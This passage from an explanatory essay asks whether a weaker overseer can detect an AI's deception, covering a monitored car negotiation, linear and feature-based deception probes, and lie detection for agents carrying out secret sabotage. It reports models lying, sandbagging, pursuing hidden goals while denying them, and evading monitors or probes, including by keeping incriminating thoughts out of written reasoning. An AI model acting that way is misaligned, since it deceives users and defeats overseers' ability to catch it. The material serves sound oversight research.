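The villagers in Mafia have an easier task than the nurse because they know exactly how many liars there are. The nurse doesn't know whether the model manipulated anyone, and in the bookshop experiment most of the people the chatbot steered never suspected it. A mafia player also has one definite fact to hide, and the votes and deaths provide evidence about it. A model that mentions the milder treatment once, in an unrelated sentence, has told no lie that a vote or a revealed role could expose.

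In other ways the games are harder. Villagers have to argue with the suspect and can't look anything up, while the nurse can stay out of the conversation and consult records. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well an overseer with good tools would do.

The two plateaus matter most for the comparison. People easily reach the ceiling in tic-tac-toe, but Yudkowsky's argument that human minds are far more complex than tic-tac-toe implies that the ceiling for manipulating people is very high. If so, models could keep getting better at manipulation long after people had stopped getting better at detecting it. Nobody has found that ceiling, and it can't be found from these games, because models played both sides and people have no Arena rating to put them on the same scale.

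A negotiation comes closer to open-ended influence. In *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026), one model offered another a used car for $12,600. The seller knew the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, and had instructions to hide this. In some trials, a third model with only two billion parameters read both the seller's private reasoning and its messages, and warned the buyer when the two didn't match.

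The small monitor could detect concealment by a seller with 235 billion parameters. The researchers checked 20 of its warnings about that seller and found that 18 were right, but they didn't measure how much concealment it missed. The monitor was less skilled than the seller, but it had access to the seller's reasoning. With a buyer of 27 billion parameters, the warnings raised the share of negotiations that ended without a sale from about 8% to 41%.

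The smallest buyer, which had two billion parameters like the monitor, still bought the car from the large seller more than half the time. Coffey and colleagues suggest that it lacked the negotiating skill to use what the monitor told it. If that is right, a weak overseer can recognise manipulation and still fail to protect a weak target, unless the overseer can stop the deal. But every seller in the experiment was hiding the fault, so a buyer that refused every car would have chosen correctly every time.

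## Detecting deception from a model's internal activations

The small monitor that caught the car seller hiding a failing transmission could read the seller's private reasoning. Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes, which exist even when it doesn't write out its reasoning. If an overseer can detect deception from these numbers, they don't have to judge the model's arguments.

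### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is being deceptive.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described an influential probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, rebuilt it for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, in four steps:

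1. They took two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one.
2. After each instruction they inserted the same factual sentence as if the model had written it, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth.
3. They recorded the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens. The recording stopped at about "The blue whale is the", before the sentence had said anything true or false, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction.
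4. They fitted a formula that predicts from the activations which instruction the model had received.

The formula is a logistic regression:

probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h is an activation, each w is a weight chosen by the fitting procedure, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. Then s would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability would be 82%. Researchers call the set of weights a direction because s rises as the activations move along it.

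The overseer scores a new reply by averaging over its tokens. She can set the threshold by scoring replies that she knows are honest and choosing a value that only 1% of them exceed.

### Reading the persuader instead of the argument

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts but tested it on more elaborate deception. In one test, a model playing a trading bot could act on an inside tip and then lie about it to its boss. Another involved sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC on such tests was between 0.96 and 0.999.

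A probe seems to be an exception to the claim that an overseer must be as persuasive as the AI to detect its manipulation. It computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, which takes no persuasive skill, and neither does reading the result. The probe's weights stay fixed during the conversation, so the model can't gradually persuade it as it can a model judge. Even a model that argues better than any person might have activations that reveal its deception.

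An overseer needs access to the model's activations to use a probe. A hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see the activations, so the developer would have to run the probe.

The method also worked much less well when Natarajan and colleagues tried it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies from Gemma. The probe scored 0.984 on one set but averaged 0.689, and its score of 0.518 on sandbagging was close to chance. Part of the drop may come from the change of model, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a Llama model.

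The probe's lowest score, 0.374, was on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. A score below 0.5 means that the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one case, it flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model that had been told to play a Boeing spokesperson and play down awkward facts. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the answer because it didn't suit the role. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

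They then wrote instructions for 16 particular kinds of deception, such as concealment and bluffing, and trained a probe on each. Using the best of these probes for each set raised the average to 0.797, though they picked the best ones after seeing the results. Probes trained on labelled replies from the same set they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Gemma's activations therefore contained enough information to separate the replies, but a probe could do so reliably only when trained on examples of the right kind, which someone has to supply and label correctly.

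### Who can label the examples

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough reliable examples of strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect fools birds without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which decided on them. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it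 may have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

Role-play also makes deception hard to label. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, although the model may have treated the exchange as fiction.

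Instructions can also change what a model believes, to the extent that it believes anything. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen may have been closer to an honest mistake than a lie. Models also make false statements out of ignorance, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier honesty benchmarks often failed to distinguish ignorance from deception.

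Being more persuasive wouldn't help an overseer resolve any of these doubts. A professional con artist could study Gemini's answer to the President and still not know whether the model took the scene seriously. Finding out requires an experiment. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Researchers can similarly vary what a model has been told about its listener and see whether its lies change.

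A probe could still depend on reviewers' skill if its training labels come from their opinions of a text. Reviewers who miss subtle manipulation would label it honest, and the probe would learn their mistakes. They might avoid this by labelling only crude manipulation, which is easier to recognise, and hoping the probe also responds to the subtle kind. Smith and colleagues don't rule out such generalisation, but they point out that nobody can test for it without reliable examples of strategic deception.

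A model's written reasoning can also supply labels. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, researchers can label the reply deceptive with little doubt. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception they knew of still depended on written reasoning, which also makes that reasoning worth monitoring directly. But written reasoning isn't always an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. If every deceptive example includes talk of deceiving, a probe might learn to recognise that talk instead of the deception, and any deception the model never mentioned would be labelled "honest".

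A model's written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites several cases in which developers accidentally put training pressure on written reasoning, which could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The paper also cites evidence that models are becoming more capable without writing their reasoning down.

### What a probe learns from honest examples

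An overseer who can't find labelled examples of deception might train a probe only on honest conversations, where she knows which statements are true. She might then use the probe to detect which statements the model represents as true when it lies. Jayabahu shows how this can go wrong.

He used a game in which a model is given a secret value, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

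| Listener | Secret value | Answer that the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In conversations with an ally, the secret value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be reading either one. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so a probe that reads the required answer will give the opposite of the secret value.

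Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. Probes fitted only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value when the model talked to the rival. Probes fitted on a mixture of both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, even though the first score alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide it. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the mixing.

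Testing a probe on additional honest conversations doesn't reveal the problem. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both identified the truth perfectly when the model spoke to allies. When both were tested on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The game is very simple, and in the main experiments the prompt stated the secret value, so the probe may have been detecting information copied from the prompt. In another version, the model had to work out the value from the lengths of two queues. A mixed probe still reached 1.000, but only in the deeper layers, which suggests that it was detecting something the model had computed. However, that model was following an instruction to deceive, and training with rewards never produced a model that lied reliably in this version.

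The same kind of confusion had appeared with simpler material. As Jayabahu explains, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found in *Truth is Universal* that a probe fitted only on affirmative statements fails to separate truth from whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. Adding negative statements to the data used to fit the probe separated the two.

The remedy in the game requires labelled lies, and Jayabahu says an overseer may have none from a model that nobody has caught lying. She could tell the model to lie and record the results, but those lies may differ from the ones she is worried about. Studies he cites found that training can also make probes fail, sometimes even when developers never trained the model against the probe.

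### Features with "deception" in their name

Some tools seem to remove the need for labelled examples of lies. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. A language model then names each feature, and an overseer could search for names that mention deception and watch those features.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which players hide which side they are on. Each model joined late in a game as the secret leader of one side, and the other players asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

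The researchers examined features in a few of these models. Those with names like "deception and betrayal" rarely activated when the models lied, although a feature about secrecy did activate. The researchers then turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and it kept lying. Turning down the banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method can work. A feature named after betrayal may respond to stories about betrayal but play no part when the model betrays someone.

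The researchers got better results when they ignored the features' names. Using 149 prompts about insider trading, they compared replies that carried out a trade with replies that refused, and the overall activation patterns looked clearly different. But the features that differed most concerned things like securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they may have shown only whether a reply was about making a trade. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. Their results are still a good reason to test a feature on known lies before trusting its name.

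### The same words from two models

The best recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model itself takes to be false. They collected 163,016 transcripts, most of which contain enough information to show whether the last reply is true. For example, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and it says yes. People labelling such replies need to read carefully, but they don't need to be persuasive.

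Their probes are more complex than a single weighted sum, and the best ones read several layers and many tokens together. An action is neither true nor false, so to use the probes on an AI agent working with software tools, the researchers give them a statement to score. After each action, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No", which is a lie if the agent has been working on a secret task, then fill in "Yes" and compare the probe's scores for the two answers.

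In two test environments, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976 and cost far more to run. The gap was wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model tested caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's actions after the sabotage had begun than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a leading open model. However, the monitors couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, and the agents were following instructions to carry out the secret task.

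Probes also tended to work better on larger models than on smaller ones from the same family. For an overseer whose abilities are falling behind the AI's, this is more encouraging than the results of the games, where she lost more often as her opponent improved. Nobody measured how persuasive the models were, but if larger models are more persuasive, the probes remained effective without matching their persuasive skill.

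In another experiment, the researchers used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another. No reader, however persuasive, could tell the lie from the truth by the words alone. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for the last.

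This is strong evidence against the strong form of the equal-skill claim, at least for lies, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers kept only lies that the model's written reasoning revealed. They removed the reasoning before applying the probe, but the result is still little evidence about lies that the reasoning never mentions. Second, asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, and measuring how strongly it leaned towards yes or no, worked about as well as the probe (median AUROC 0.913 versus 0.908). A model trained to deny things more firmly might defeat the simpler method, but this experiment doesn't show that the probe would do better.

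One version steered business customers towards renting computers from Bird Labs, an invented company, and behaved normally with free users. When it falsely denied having this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When it denied the goal to free users, the probe caught only 2%, no better than chance, so an inspector who tested only the free service would not find the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in the character it adopts for free users, doesn't believe it has the goal.

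### How many alarms are right

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and has a 1% false-positive rate, and one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. The table shows the results for 100,000 replies. In the last row, the nurse checks the facts in every flagged reply. Suppose her check catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly marks 10% of the honest ones as deceptive, and her errors are unrelated to the probe's.

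| | Deceptive | Honest | Share of these that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the probe | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Still suspect after the nurse's check | 86 | 100 | 46% |

Only about 9% of the probe's alarms are correct, so the hospital shouldn't treat an alarm as proof. But the probe has cut the number of replies the nurse has to read from 100,000 to 1,094. By checking those against a separate source of evidence, such as the hospital's records, she can raise the share of correct alarms close to half. She would gain very little by relying on her impression of whether the model sounded honest.

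Long tasks make false alarms more likely. If each honest step has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 50 honest steps has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues found false alarms in the longer of their two environments and addressed them by asking specifically about a hidden side task, which helps an overseer who knows what kind of misconduct to look for. They also set their 1% thresholds using the test data itself, so the rate could be higher in real use, where they warn that false alarms may be a problem.

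### Steering with true statements

A probe for falsehoods should not flag the model's statement to the patient that 90% of people survive the operation, because the statement is true. Hollinsworth and colleagues say they don't try to detect misleading but true statements. They also left many borderline cases out of one test, which used answers to politically sensitive questions from models developed in China. They kept only answers that another model rated as almost certainly truthful or almost certainly containing a falsehood. An answer that misled by selecting true facts might have received a middling rating and been excluded.

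Probes for deceptive intent come closer to what the nurse needs. Natarajan and colleagues covered 16 kinds of deception, including concealment, evasion and partial truth, which don't require a false statement. Their evasion probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on replies from a model they had told to evade, but several probes meant for other kinds of deception also did well on those replies. In one of Jayabahu's controls, probes could distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive even when the reply gave no answer. A high score may therefore mean only that the model was told to deceive, which isn't the case for a model that slants its advice because of its training.

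Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes to predict whether a conversation had persuaded someone, that person's personality traits, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe for whether persuasion had succeeded worked best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would give. In one example, its score dropped when the person refused and rose again when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes.

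These probes use activations from a small Llama model that processed each finished conversation, not from the persuading model, so they are an efficient way of analysing text. They could flag an emotional appeal, but they can't access the persuader's reason for making it. They also track whether persuasion succeeded, and both fair persuasion and manipulation can succeed. Jaipersaud and colleagues expect the approach to be most useful when applied to the persuading model itself, and they suggest studying manipulation in later work.

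A probe for manipulation may be harder to build than one for lies. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can generalise only if the model's deceptions have something in common internally. They compare this to a chess program that often wins with discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component for such attacks, because its search finds each one separately. Flattering someone, inventing a deadline and burying a treatment option have less in common than two lies do, so a model's activations may contain no single sign of manipulation.

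The added question offers a way around this problem. After the conversation, the nurse, or the developer on her behalf, could ask the model, "Did you choose the survival figure to make him more likely to agree?" If it did and knows it did, "No" is a knowing falsehood, and a probe for lies might detect it even though everything the patient heard was true. The Bird Labs experiment is similar, since that model also steered customers and denied it. Asking the question requires no rhetorical skill, and the model cannot respond with a persuasive explanation because the probe scores answers that the overseer fills in.

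A hospital without access to activations could try the cruder method in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). After a suspected lie, the researchers asked the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and fed the answers to a simple classifier. They trained the classifier on lies that GPT-3.5 was instructed to tell, but it also worked on other models and on lies in a sales conversation. Those models are long out of date, so the hospital would have to test the method again on its own model.

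Developers could test the probe by instructing a model to pursue a secret goal of filling operating slots in a random half of its practice conversations. In both halves, they would allow the model to make only true statements. The random assignment would supply the labels, so nobody would have to recognise manipulation by reading. Developers should then try the probe on a model that acquired the goal through training, to check that the probe isn't just detecting the instruction.

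The method fails if the model's activations don't represent its own bias. The model that summarised loan applications may have written harsher summaries for some nationalities out of habit, with no intent to mislead represented in its activations. If it denied favouring anyone, a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong with the answer. Comparing its summaries for equally qualified applicants of different nationalities would still reveal the bias.
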